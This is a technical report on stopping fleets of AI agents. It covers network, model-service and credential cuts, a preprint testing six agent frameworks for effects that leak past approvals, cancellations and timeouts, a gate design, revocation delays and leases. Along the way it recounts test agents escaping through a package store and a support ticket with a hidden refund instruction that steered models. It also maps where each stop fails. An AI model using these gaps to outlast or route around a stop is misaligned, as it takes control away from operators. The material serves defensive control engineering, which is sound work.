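The damage to other systems depends on how keys were assigned, long before the emergency. If the 20 agents share a key with the company's web shop, revoking it also stops refunds at the checkout, so the person on duty will hesitate to do it. The NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity and only the credentials its task requires, short-lived ones where possible. With separate keys, an operator can cut off one agent and leave the other 19 working.

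### The network

The strongest reason to put a stop at the network is that a firewall rule blocking a machine's outgoing traffic cuts every network route, including routes nobody knew about. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package store whose designers had not meant it as an exit, and a list of approved tools would not have included it.

A firewall rule that blocks new connections works immediately, but many firewalls let existing connections continue, so the operator has to close those too. The rule doesn't stop the agent from making changes on its own machine, or outside services from acting on requests and standing instructions they already have. Perez adds the channel agents use to communicate to his original six possible places to interrupt them. In July that channel ran through the same package store, which was inside OpenAI's network, so blocking only outgoing internet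 traffic would not have closed it.

Network rules often affect more than the agents being stopped. OpenAI at first denied outbound access to every workload in its research environment, including work unrelated to the attack. A broad rule may also cut off the logs and remote connection that responders need to see what is happening. In most companies a network team or a cloud provider controls these rules, so the agents' operator may have to wait for them to make the change.

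Operators can make the cut narrower by preparing for it. The NCSC recommends denying connections by default where possible and allowing only those the agent needs. It also recommends separating the environment where agents act, the supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model from one another. If the billing agents have their own network segment, with a separate path for logs, the operator can isolate them without affecting the web shop.

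### The model service and the hardware

An agent needs the model for each new decision, so cutting the link between them prevents further decisions, including ones that would affect only the agent's own machine. Blocking network access prevents the agent's decisions from reaching other systems. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to restrict both the model link and network access.

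Cutting the model link also stops unlisted agents, such as sub-agents and runaway copies, from getting responses if they use the same account with the model provider. But a single model output can contain several tool calls, and the harness will carry out any it has already received. Queues and scheduled jobs also continue, because they don't need the model. Some harnesses switch to a second provider when the first stops responding, which would reduce the stop to a short delay.

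A deployer can cut its own link to the model by revoking its key for the model service or blocking the service's address. Only the provider can stop the model itself, and that affects every customer. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June interrupted what Perez describes as a service used by hundreds of millions of people. Stopping an entire model makes sense when the model is the danger, as OpenAI decided in July, but it is out of proportion to a billing error. A company that runs an open model on its own servers can either cut the link or stop the model, and it needs to know what else uses those servers.

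A stop can also act at the processors, the layer below the model service. Perez cites proposals for chips with a security module that ties their operation to a periodically renewed licence key, and for firmware that stops a chip unless the manufacturer or a regulator authorises it from time to time. Such a mechanism would give a state or a chip maker a stop that the model's operator could not easily refuse. Perez finds no law in force that covers stops at the processors or the power supply. Export controls restrict who can acquire the chips but do not control what the chips do afterwards.

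Whoever runs the building can already cut power to the machines. This ends all computation on them, but it may corrupt the logs that investigators need, and it has no effect on a refund that is already with the payment provider.

### A request with a deadline

An in-band stop message is useful if an out-of-band stop follows at a fixed time. The message gives a working agent the chance to finish cleanly, and safety doesn't depend on whether the agent obeys it. Munirathinam's results invite the objection that an in-band stop is useless because an agent that obeys it probably wasn't the problem, which is right if the message is the only stop.

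Suppose the company has to take its billing agents offline because the payment provider has announced urgent maintenance. Ten seconds before the gateway closes, the harness sends every agent an instruction to start nothing new, finish the current customer and record where it stopped. Agents that comply leave their accounts in order and a useful note for the clerk who takes over. When the gateway closes, every agent loses access, whether or not it complied.

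If every agent ignored the message and kept to its usual pace, the fleet would make about 67 more writes during the ten-second delay. The operator can reduce that number by having the gateway refuse new jobs as soon as the message goes out and allow only calls that complete a job already open.

Munirathinam's experiment also suggests that the harness should put the halt message in the conversation rather than in command output. The OpenAI models always acknowledged a halt in the conversation but never acknowledged one in command output. By logging these messages and each agent's response, the operator could see which models comply in practice.

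When the operator suspects that the agent is stealing data, sending money to a fraudster or evading its controls, the out-of-band stop should come first and without notice. A request to stop would warn the agent and give it ten more seconds to continue.

### Comparing the sites

| Site | What it stops | What it leaves running | How fast it acts | Who controls it | What else it takes down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
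| Model (instruction) | Whatever the model agrees to stop | Potentially everything | At the model's next turn, if at all | Anyone who can write to its input | Nothing |
| Harness loop | New tool calls from that loop | Calls in transit, separate sub-agents, queues, scheduled jobs | Before the next tool call | Deployer or agent vendor | The job in hand |
| Tool gateway | All calls routed through it, or chosen kinds | The model; routes that avoid the gateway | At the next call | Deployer | Other software using the gateway |
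| Credentials | Every program that holds the credential | Accepted requests; other credentials | At the next request, or when the token expires | Identity team or outside service | Everything sharing the credential |
| Network | All traffic out of the machine or segment | Local changes; work held by outside services | At once for new connections | Network team or cloud provider | Neighbouring systems, possibly logs and remote access |
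| Model service | New decisions by every agent that uses it | Tool calls already issued, queues, scheduled jobs | After the current output | Deployer for its own link; provider for the model | Every other user of the link or model |

A low-risk agent, such as one that reads invoices and drafts replies for a clerk to send, needs only a stop in the harness and its own credential. A missed stop produces some bad drafts, which the clerk can delete. The operator can first tell the agent to finish, then end the loop a few seconds later, and revoke the credential if anything still seems active. A separate gateway and a prepared network rule would cost more than the harm they prevent.

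A high-risk agent can move money, delete records or run its own commands, and the billing fleet is high-risk. The fleet's main stop should be at the gateway, which acts on all 20 agents within seconds and causes little enough disruption to use on suspicion. In an emergency, the operator should also revoke the fleet's credentials, isolate its network segment and cut its link to the model, starting all of these together. Revocation disables copies of the keys held outside the gateway, isolation closes network routes that nobody listed, and cutting the model link prevents the agents from looking for another way out. Stopping the harness can wait until investigators have saved its records, if the other four measures are in force.

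Even this combination does not stop refunds the provider has already accepted or instructions an outside service will carry out later. The operator needs a contact at each service who can cancel these, and the company has to arrange that before the agents start work.

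## Making a stop hold at the tool boundary

The billing fleet's main stop acts where the fleet's tool calls leave for outside services. The frameworks that companies use to build agents already offer an approval step that pauses a run, a cancel command and a time limit, which seem to do the same job. Khan's *Stop Means Stop*, a July 2026 preprint by an independent researcher, tests whether effects cease when someone uses these functions. Khan ran small scripted programs, without a language model, on six open-source frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. None of the frameworks passed every test that applied to it.

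### The four clauses

Khan measured the frameworks against a contract with four clauses:

1. While a run waits for approval, no gated effect takes place.
2. An effect that a person rejects never takes place.
3. After a run resumes, each effect takes place at most once.
4. Once the caller has confirmation of a cancellation or a timeout, no further effect of the run takes place.

Khan infers this contract from the functions' names and documentation; no framework's developers explicitly agreed to it. OpenAI tells developers that "the run pauses until you approve or reject it", and LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, describes its interrupt function as a way to pause the whole graph, the network of steps that makes up a run. A billing manager who reads either description will expect no money to move until a clerk has answered. The developers may have meant something narrower, so Khan calls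 the failures mismatches and leaves the developers to decide which are bugs.

### A parallel call during the pause

When one model output contains several tool calls, frameworks often run them in parallel. Suppose a billing agent's output includes one call to issue a £40 refund, which needs a clerk's approval, and another to e-mail the customer that the money is on its way. The approval step suspends only the refund call, so the e-mail goes out while the refund waits. If the clerk then rejects the refund, the customer has already been told it is coming.

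All five frameworks that can request approval before a tool runs let the parallel call through. CrewAI requests a person's comments only after the tool has run, so it has no prior approval step to test.

LangGraph works in rounds. It starts everything in a round together, and a pause takes effect only when the round ends, after the parallel call has finished. A shorter pause therefore does not help. Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and the parallel call took effect in all 20 trials at each setting.

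To find out which layouts let effects occur while a workflow is paused for approval, he generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with three to eight steps, one approval step and one to three effects. All 577 effects in the same round as the approval step occurred during the pause. None of the 363 effects behind the approval step did, nor did any of the 331 on parallel branches due in a later round. A developer can therefore prevent effects during the pause in LangGraph by placing every consequential effect behind the approval step.

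Strands Agents, which Khan did not test, lets developers interrupt either a single tool call or a whole batch before any call in it runs. Holding the batch stops both the refund and the e-mail, but it also delays any harmless lookups in the batch.

### How often models trigger the leak

The leak can occur only when a model requests a consequential call alongside another one. Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two harmless read-only tools, and gave each task to each model 100 times. GPT-4o requested the consequential call together with a harmless one in 14 per cent of the runs that used the consequential tool. The rate was 8 per cent for Llama 3.3, 4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

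The rates behind these averages differ widely between tasks. GPT-4o combined the calls in 75 of 100 runs of a clean-up task but never in a transfer task, where Claude did so in 34. The route to the model also matters, as Llama almost never combined calls when Khan reached it through a shared routing service, which seems to have suppressed parallel calls altogether.

He then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to produce the pattern, with 300 runs per model. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the consequential effect took place during the approval pause: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. The effect took place during the pause in every run where the model combined the calls.

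That last result is weak evidence about well-designed workflows. Khan's test workflow put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on a parallel one, the layout that had already leaked 577 times out of 577. If the action had been behind its own approval step, LangGraph would have withheld it. The 215 runs show how often these models' requests triggered a leak in a workflow that permits one.

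On more natural tasks, models mostly make their changes one at a time. Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls by GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The models often looked things up in parallel and then acted in sequence. None of the 71 batches with a consequential call also contained a harmless read. Claude never put more than one write in a batch, but GPT-4o did so in 9 of its 52 batches with a consequential call, so approving one write would not have held back the others.

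Whether a model requests two actions at once seems to depend more on the task than on the model's caution. When Khan wrote five tasks that each required two independent effects, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Refunding a customer and sending the confirmation is another such task. In τ-bench's reference solutions, 45 of the 115 shop tasks need at least two writes.

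An attacker can also provoke the pattern. When Khan hid a refund instruction in a support ticket, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none.

No one knows how often this happens in real deployments. Khan found 13 public reports of these kinds of failures in the frameworks' issue trackers. Five concern parallel approvals, but none describes anyone seeing an effect take place while a decision was pending. An operator who never learned when the e-mail was sent would not know to report it.

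### The same refund twice

A run that pauses for an hour has to save its state. LangGraph saves this state at the boundaries between steps, and when the run resumes, it restarts the interrupted step from its first line. If that step issues a £40 refund and then asks a clerk to approve the wording of an e-mail, the step restarts after the clerk approves and issues the refund again.

LangGraph and LangGraph.js repeated effects in this way. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK did not, because they record completed work and check that record when they resume. Khan could not run this test on CrewAI.

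LangChain documents this behaviour and advises developers to place effects after the interrupt or in a separate step. It also advises them to make any effect before the interrupt idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing further. Developers can easily overlook this advice in a large program. In the LangChain forum post *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer whose steps began with code that was supposed to run exactly once described splitting each step in two as ceremony that the software forced on the team.

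LangChain also recommends rereading prices, stock and policies after a long pause. Likewise, if a clerk approves a refund that has waited since the morning, the tool should first check that nobody has refunded the payment in the meantime.

### Calls that land after a cancellation or timeout

Cancelling a run interrupts the code that is waiting for a tool, but the tool itself may keep running. Python programs often hand a slow operation to a worker thread, which runs alongside the main program. The main program can stop waiting for the thread but cannot force it to stop. If the thread is processing a refund, for example, it can still send the money after the operator sees that the run was cancelled.

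Khan observed this in all five Python frameworks. In three of them he also tested a tool written as a coroutine, which Python can interrupt while it waits, and the same operation cancelled cleanly. Whether the cancel button works therefore depends on how each tool is written, which the person pressing the button cannot see. In LangGraph.js the effect went through even when the tool was written as a coroutine, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt an operation that has begun.

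Timeouts fail for the same reason, and a program that receives one often tries again. If the first refund also goes through, the customer gets £80.

| Framework | Parallel effect during approval | Repeated effect on resuming | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
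| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No; it rejects the unsafe setting |
| CrewAI | No approval before the call | Not tested | Yes, from a worker thread | No; it reports the timeout only after the effect |

LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework have no time limit for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline for them in the surrounding program. The CrewAI entry is hardly better than a failure, because the caller waits past its deadline and the effect still happens.

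The results come from particular releases, and Khan checked a second release only for LangGraph. Anyone choosing a framework should repeat the tests on the version they intend to run.

### What a durable-execution engine fixes

Engineers often respond to problems like these by moving to a durable-execution engine, which records the result of every completed step so that a program can continue after a crash. Khan ran his tests on Temporal, the best known of these engines, and it fixed the repeated effect. When he shut the program down and made Temporal rebuild the run from its history, Temporal used the recorded result of a step from before the approval pause instead of running the step again, so its effect happened only once.

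The other three failures remained. An effect in a parallel branch occurred while the run waited for a decision, though Temporal does not claim that waiting in one branch pauses the others. Effects also occurred after a cancellation and after a timeout.

According to Temporal's documentation page *Activity Execution*, an activity (a step that does outside work) must send regular progress signals, called heartbeats, to receive a cancellation, and its code may then ignore the cancellation. In Khan's test, an activity with heartbeats cancelled cleanly and one without them did not. With a recent server, an activity can detect a cancellation without heartbeats by using a token, according to a Temporal library's documentation on cljdoc, but the activity's code still has to check the token.

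Temporal's protection against repetition also has a limit that Khan did not test, because he allowed only one attempt per activity to keep retries out of his results. If a worker sends the refund and crashes before reporting back, Temporal cannot detect this directly, so it waits for the timeout and retries the activity according to the retry settings. The refund could then go out twice unless the payment provider recognises the duplicate.

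### A gate outside the framework

Khan explains why better pausing alone cannot fix a framework with parallel branches. When an approval step suspends only its own branch, the other branches' effects can be handled in three ways. They can wait for the decision, which gives up the speed of running the branches in parallel. They can go ahead before the decision, which is the leak. Or each effect can require permission from a component that the parallel schedule does not control.

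A framework's developers could build that component in. Khan built it as a separate program, SoundGate, so that an operator can use one gate for several frameworks without waiting for each to change. The gateway for tool calls is a natural place to run it.

The gate identifies each effect by a run and a key. The run is the unit that an operator can stop, and the key is a stable name for one intended effect, such as "refund:payment-2". The logic is short:

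```
submit(run, key, needs_approval):
    if run is stopped:               return REFUSED_STOPPED
    if (run, key) is released:       return REFUSED_DUPLICATE
    if (run, key) is rejected:       return REFUSED_REJECTED
    if (run, key) is held
       or needs_approval:
        record (run, key) as held;     return HELD
    record (run, key) as released;     return RELEASE

decide(run, key, approved):
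    if run is stopped:               return REFUSED_STOPPED
    if (run, key) is released:       return REFUSED_DUPLICATE
    if (run, key) is not held:       return REFUSED
    remove the hold
    if approved:
        record (run, key) as released; return RELEASE
    record (run, key) as rejected;     return REFUSED_REJECTED

stop(run):
    record run as stopped
    drop all of its holds
```

The tool makes its outside call only after receiving RELEASE, and does nothing if it gets any other answer. Because the gate checks for a stopped run before anything else, no approval can override a stop. The gate processes one request at a time, so two simultaneous approvals cannot both release the same refund.

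A hold pauses one effect while the rest of the run continues, so the agent can keep reading invoices while a refund waits. The gate therefore releases any effect the company has not marked as needing approval. If only refunds are marked, the e-mail announcing the refund still goes out during the pause, which repeats the original failure. The company has to mark the e-mail too, or have the tool send it only after the refund has succeeded. These marks belong in the tool's configuration, where the model cannot change them.

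A key that combines the type of effect with the payment number stays the same however often the framework repeats a step. Some frameworks give each call an identifier, but if that identifier changes when a step restarts, a gate that uses it as the key cannot recognise the duplicate. A gate that computes the key from the call's contents also misses the duplicate if the model changes even one word when it rewrites an e-mail. If two different refunds share a key, the gate wrongly refuses the second, but somebody will notice.

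### One refund through a stop

Suppose that in run 7 a billing agent is handling the complaint about the duplicate £40 payment, and the company requires approval for both refunds and refund e-mails.

1. At 14:00:00 the agent requests the refund and the e-mail together. The refund tool submits run 7 with "refund:payment-2", the e-mail tool submits run 7 with "email:payment-2", and the gate answers HELD to both.
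2. At 14:00:20 a supervisor notices that other refunds are wrong and stops run 7. The gate records the run as stopped and drops both holds.
3. At 14:00:25 a clerk, whose screen has not refreshed, approves the refund. The gate answers REFUSED_STOPPED.
4. At 14:00:30 the framework restarts the interrupted step and submits the refund again, with the same result.
5. At 14:00:40 a worker thread left over from the run finishes a calculation and submits an invoice correction, which the gate also refuses.

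The payment provider's ledger shows no refund for payment 2, although the framework's code kept running for at least 20 seconds after the stop.

If the clerk had approved the refund at 14:00:19, the tool would have received RELEASE and sent the request, and the stop one second later could not have recalled it. Khan's gate does not track a call after releasing it. An operator who needs to know when the stop is complete should have each tool report when its call returns, so that the gate can list the calls still in transit when the stop occurs.

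A refund can also be lost if the tool crashes after receiving RELEASE but before sending the request, because the gate will reject the next attempt as a duplicate. The design guarantees at most one refund, so someone has to compare the gate's releases with the provider's ledger to find the customers who received nothing.

Restarting the work under a new run number needs another safeguard. The gate recognises duplicates only within a run, because different runs may legitimately use the same key. If run 7 refunded payment 2 before the stop and run 8 takes up the same complaint, the gate will allow a second refund. Many payment services accept their own idempotency key and will not process the same key twice. Deriving that key from the payment number alone prevents the second refund.

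### Cost and verification

Khan repeated his 1,200 live runs with the gate in place, and no effect took place before a decision. The gate also blocked every failure he had found in the six frameworks, provided the tools consulted it.

To see whether the gate disrupted legitimate work, he ran 20 shop episodes from τ-bench in which every write went through the gate and was approved immediately. All 20 writes succeeded, and the gate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, in episodes that lasted over half a minute. Twenty episodes are too few to detect a small drop in how many tasks the agent completes.

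The gate admitted about 12,000 effects a second in a separate load test on one workstation, with 128 programs submitting at once and each decision saved to disk before the gate answered. The median wait was about 7 milliseconds, or about 10 with fewer programs. The 20 billing agents need fewer than seven admissions a second. The wrapper that connects a Python tool to the gate is 22 lines long, so most of the work of adopting the gate is finding every tool that has an effect.

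Khan used proof-checking software to verify that, in a model of the gate's logic, the gate never releases a marked effect before approval, a rejected effect, the same effect twice, or anything from a stopped run. An exhaustive search of the model's states, about 75 million in the largest case, found no violation. He then ran the model and the actual program through 12 million random operations and found no difference in their answers. This is a strong test of the program but does not prove it correct.

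The checking found two faults. In the first, resubmitting a held effect without its approval mark released the effect but left the old hold in place, so a later approval could release it again. The test for an existing hold in the pseudocode above prevents this. In the second, a late rejection left an effect recorded as both released and rejected.

Khan alone designed the tests, built the gate and reported that it passed them. The published code and logs allow others to repeat the work, and the core logic is small enough for a competent engineer to review in an afternoon.

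### Complete mediation

The proofs cover only the gate's decisions, so they don't apply to a tool that acts without calling the gate. Khan assumes complete mediation, meaning that every path to an effect passes through the gate, but each operator has to ensure this.

If mediation depends on developers remembering to add the wrapper, some tool in a real company will always bypass the gate. For example, if a developer adds a tool for goodwill credits and forgets its 22-line wrapper, the agents can give away money during a stop without any sign of a fault. Khan's program for finding unwrapped tools catches only direct calls to functions that somebody has already registered as having effects.

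The operating system can enforce the condition more reliably. Khan used two features of Linux to confine the tools' processes so that they could open network connections only to the gate. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, it then produces an error the first time it runs, and the developer finds out in testing. Khan ran all five Python frameworks under one of these restrictions, and the gate still passed its tests.

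A tool confined this strictly cannot reach the payment provider either. This problem did not arise in Khan's tests because their effects were simulated on the same machine. In a live system, a forwarding program on the gate's side must make each call the gate releases, and that program, not the tool, should hold the provider's credential. The gate can then block a call without relying on the tool to comply.

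The list of permitted destinations should contain as few entries as possible besides the gate. An exception for a package store, for example, would reopen the route that OpenAI's test agents took in July.

Network restrictions also don't prevent local effects, such as writing a file that another program acts on. In a further test, an unconfined tool could write files, open a local connection to another program and create shared memory, and a stricter Linux profile blocked all three. Khan did not build equivalents for other operating systems. The operator cannot confine tools that a vendor runs on its own servers, so it has to disable those with effects or rely on the vendor's stop.

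Models can also request tools that do not exist. Llama did so in 117 of 1,000 runs, including requests for a made-up tool that would create a restocking order. If the harness passes unknown tool names to a general-purpose handler, these requests might run without going through the gate, so the harness should reject them.

Some operations take effect at more than one point. A card payment may have an authorisation, which reserves the money, and then a capture, which collects it. Each step needs its own key and admission, and the company has to decide which one a person approves. If the capture is refused after the authorisation succeeds, the customer's money stays reserved until somebody releases it.

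### When the gate itself fails

Routing every write through one program, the gate, creates a single point of failure. If the gate doesn't respond, the tools can either refuse to write (fail closed) or write anyway (fail open). A gate whose tools fail open offers little protection, because anyone who can crash or overload it can remove the stop.

Khan's tools fail closed, meaning that they do not act when the gate is unavailable. The tool did not run when he left the gate switched off, and it blocked its next effect when he killed the gate mid-session. The gate saves released effects and stopped runs to disk, so it still recognised them after a restart. It does not save holds on effects awaiting approval. Losing a hold is safe because the effect has not happened, but the tool has to submit the effect again before anyone can approve it.

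The drawback is reduced availability. If the gate is down for ten minutes, it blocks 4,000 writes from the billing fleet and delays customers' refunds. That is usually better than allowing writes that nobody could have stopped. An operator can divide the runs among several gates so that one failure halts only some of the agents.

Keeping copies of the gate's records on several servers shortens an outage. Khan ran three servers and killed the leader. Another took over within 1.9 seconds and still blocked a repeat of a refund that the first had already released. However, all three ran on one machine, he tested only one failure, and his proofs do not cover the software that keeps the copies in agreement. With an artificial round-trip network delay of 10 milliseconds, the median admission took 21.5 milliseconds, which is too short for a billing customer to notice.

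A gate that runs but gives wrong answers is more dangerous than one that has crashed. A forged approval would release a held refund, so Khan's gate rejects any decision without a valid cryptographic signature. The signing secret must be stored where the agents cannot read it. The signature offers no protection if someone steals the secret or a clerk approves everything without looking.

Holds can also accumulate when no clerk is available. A timer program can reject any effect that has waited too long, and the gate will then refuse a late approval. The rejection should appear on a staff screen, because staff still owe the customer an answer.

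Failing open is reasonable only where blocking a needed action would do more harm than allowing an unwanted one. The clearest example is the alarm that tells staff the gate is down, which should bypass the gate.

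## Matching permissions to the stop

The gate can stop one billing agent and leave the other 19 working only if each request shows which agent made it. That depends on how the company assigned identities and credentials beforehand. The same choices determine how long a credential keeps working after the operator revokes it, and whether an agent can undo the stop.

### One identity for each agent

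Suppose 20 billing agents share one key to the payment provider, and agent 7 starts refunding the wrong people. The provider can refuse the key, which stops all 20, or accept it, which lets agent 7 continue. The ledger shows the same key beside every refund, so somebody also has to work out which refunds agent 7 issued.

Running an agent under a person's account causes further problems. If an agent uses a clerk's login, disabling the login locks out the clerk just when the company needs clerks to check refunds. The agent's refunds also appear in the records under the clerk's name, and the agent stops unexpectedly when the clerk leaves and IT closes the account. Identity services can separate the agent from the person. In Microsoft's system, when an agent acts for a person, its token lists the person as the subject and the agent as the actor. A service that checks both can block the agent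 without locking out the person.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It recommends that developers make each agent a distinct principal, meaning an account holder with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. It also recommends keeping a registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing any agent or key that is not in the registry. An unregistered copy of an agent then has no access that would need to be revoked. The guidance reports no tests and its scenarios are hypothetical, so it is better evidence of what the agencies agree on than of what works.

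Cloud providers offer different ways to single out an agent. On Amazon's cloud, AWS, a program gets access by assuming a role, which is a named set of permissions. Each use of the role starts a session with temporary credentials. According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, denying all permissions to the role cuts off every session that uses it, which would stop all 20 agents. To stop only agent 7, the operator can deny requests that carry its source identity, a label that the harness must set for each agent when its session starts. The label cannot change afterwards, and it persists if the session takes on another role.

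Microsoft's identity service, Entra, gives an agent an identity but no credentials. A shared template, the blueprint, holds the credentials and obtains tokens for every agent of its kind. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how an administrator can disable one agent, all agents of one kind, or every agent identity in the organisation. Agents built with earlier versions of Microsoft's tools may have ordinary application identities, which a block on agent identities would miss. Agents must not be able to read the blueprint's credentials, because an agent that had them could obtain tokens for the others of its kind.

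### What revocation does to each kind of credential

An API key is a secret string that a service looks up in its records at each request. Deleting the record should end access, but a large service runs on many servers, and the deletion reaches them at different times. Leon measured this delay for the security vendor Aikido (*Google API keys keep working after you delete them*) by deleting keys and sending three to five requests a second until none succeeded. In ten trials, the deleted keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79 per cent of requests succeeded in one trial and 5 per cent in another. A harness that retries failed calls would therefore often succeed with a deleted key during this delay.

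Google closed Leon's report without a fix, apparently because it considers the delay a known property of the system. But he found that Google's service account keys stopped working in about five seconds and its newer Gemini keys in about a minute, so a service of that size can revoke keys faster.

A signed access token remains valid until it expires, even if the operator revokes the agent's access before then. The issuer writes the holder's identity, permissions and expiry time into the token and signs it cryptographically. The service that receives the token checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, so it does not detect a revocation in the issuer's records.

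A refresh token lasts longer than an access token, and a program exchanges it for new access tokens. Revoking the refresh token prevents the next exchange but leaves the current access token working.

An application opens a session by accepting a login and issuing its own session token, often stored in a browser. Microsoft notes that Entra cannot directly revoke this token, so the application must revoke it. An agent using a browser with a saved login may therefore keep its access after the administrator disables its account. AWS similarly warns that users of some applications can keep access for up to an hour after their main session expires.

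A delegated grant lets someone act on behalf of a person or company. Withdrawing the grant stops new tokens from being issued under it, but signed tokens already issued can keep working until they expire. If an agent has passed part of its permission to a sub-agent, the operator also has to find that second grant. The Five Eyes guidance therefore prohibits agents from starting unapproved delegations without an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

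The order of these steps matters because a harness may log in again automatically. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that revoking a role's current sessions does not affect a user who assumes the role afterwards. If an operator revokes the sessions but leaves the role available, the agents may resume work a second later. It is safer to block new sessions first and then revoke the existing ones.

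### Documented delays

Even at a single provider, the delay depends heavily on which setting the operator changes. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a policy change typically takes effect in two minutes but can take seven minutes or longer. Changes to its groups' membership can take hours, and removing a member generally takes longer than adding one. In Entra, group membership changes can take up to a day, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*.

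The last column gives the number of writes the billing fleet would make during each delay, assuming it keeps its usual pace and the service accepts every request until the delay ends.

| Action | Delay | Writes at 400 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a Google service account key | About 5 seconds (measured) | About 33 |
| Change an access policy at Google Cloud | Typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or longer | 800 to 2,800 or more |
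| Change a role's policy at AWS | "A few minutes" | 400 for each minute |
| Disable a Microsoft user account, at services that receive revocation events | Up to 15 minutes | Up to 6,000 |
| Delete a Google API key | About 8 to 23 minutes (measured) | About 3,200 to 9,200 |
| Wait for a one-hour Microsoft access token to expire | Up to 60 minutes | Up to 24,000 |
| Remove a member from a Microsoft group | Up to a day | Up to 576,000 |

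On AWS, an operator can stop an agent quickly even if its credentials are long-lived. Temporary credentials can last up to 36 hours, but AWS checks their permissions at every request, so a denial takes effect within minutes. The operator has to write an explicit denial, because only removing the agent's permissions leaves in place any access that a resource, such as a storage folder, grants the agent through its own policy.

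### Short tokens or a check at every call

If the payment provider checks only the signature and the expiry time, billing agents with 60-minute tokens can make up to 24,000 writes after revocation (60 minutes × 400 writes a minute). Five-minute tokens reduce the maximum to 2,000. If the agents obtained their tokens at evenly spread times, the tokens have half their lifetime left on average, which allows about 12,000 writes with 60-minute tokens or 1,000 with five-minute tokens. At ten seconds a write, a clerk would need almost 67 hours to check all 24,000.

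Shorter token lifetimes make the agents more dependent on the issuer. The fleet would renew its tokens 240 times an hour instead of 20, and an issuer outage of more than five minutes would stop every agent. Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and found they made applications less reliable without eliminating the risk. Its customers were mostly running office applications, which are harder to adapt than 20 agents under one company's control, but the agents would depend on the issuer in the same way.

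The alternative is for the service to check with the issuer on every call that the token is still valid, a procedure known as introspection. Revocation then takes effect at the next call. A 20-millisecond check would add less than 1 per cent to a billing agent's three-second cycle. But if the issuer does not respond, the service has to either allow the call (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed).

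The Five Eyes guidance favours checking each request through a central decision point. In one of its scenarios, a customer-support agent relies on permissions checked earlier. An attacker compromises a scheduling component, uses those stale permissions to reach account functions, and then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes a third method, in which issuers and services can notify each other directly when something relevant to security changes. The service checks each token against the revocations it has received, so it doesn't have to ask the issuer at every call. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes. Because it no longer relies on expiry alone, Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours.

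Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer token lifetimes are not necessarily good. If the notice never reached a service, the billing fleet could make up to 672,000 writes before a 28-hour token expired.

Coverage is also narrow for software identities. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the system covers only their requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to data such as mail and files. Developers have to opt in, and the system excludes managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft handles for the customer. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that an administrator can revoke an application's access by marking it as compromised, but this works quickly only if the application's tokens support continuous access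 evaluation. Otherwise the tokens last another 60 to 90 minutes.

The billing company can avoid most of these delays by giving the payment provider's credential only to the forwarding program behind the gate. Each agent then has just a credential for the gate, which the gate checks against its own list at every call. The operator can stop agent 7 by removing its entry from the list. Token lifetimes still matter for any access that bypasses the gate.

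### Leases

Revocation works only if the operator's instruction arrives. A lease is a permission that lapses unless a controller, a program outside the agents, renews it at short intervals, so losing the connection to the controller is enough to stop the agent. For the billing fleet, a 30-second lease could work like this:

1. Every ten seconds, the controller sends the gate a renewal for each agent that the operator has not stopped.
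2. The gate records when the renewal arrived by its own clock, and admits that agent's calls for the next 30 seconds.
3. If 30 seconds pass without another renewal, the gate refuses the agent's calls until one arrives.

The gate has to enforce the expiry because an agent that can edit its harness could remove a check placed in it. For a deliberate stop, the operator should also instruct the gate directly, so that the stop takes effect at the next call. If that instruction is lost but the controller has recorded the stop, or if the controller is cut off, the lease limits the fleet to about 200 further writes.

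Choosing the interval means weighing those writes against the writes that a controller outage would delay. When the controller fails, each lease has between 20 and 30 seconds left, so an outage of less than 20 seconds has no effect and one of 30 seconds or more stops the whole fleet. A ten-minute outage would delay at least 3,800 writes. With a five-minute lease renewed every minute, the same outage would delay only 2,000 to 2,400 writes, but the fleet could make up to 2,000 writes after losing its connection.

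The lease should therefore outlast the controller's routine interruptions, but be no longer than the company is willing to let the agents run uncontrolled. If the controller takes 15 seconds to restart, a 10-second lease would stop the fleet at every software update, while a 30-second lease would not. Adding a second controller reduces outages, but every stop command must then reach both, or the one that did not receive it will keep renewing the leases of an agent the operator has stopped.

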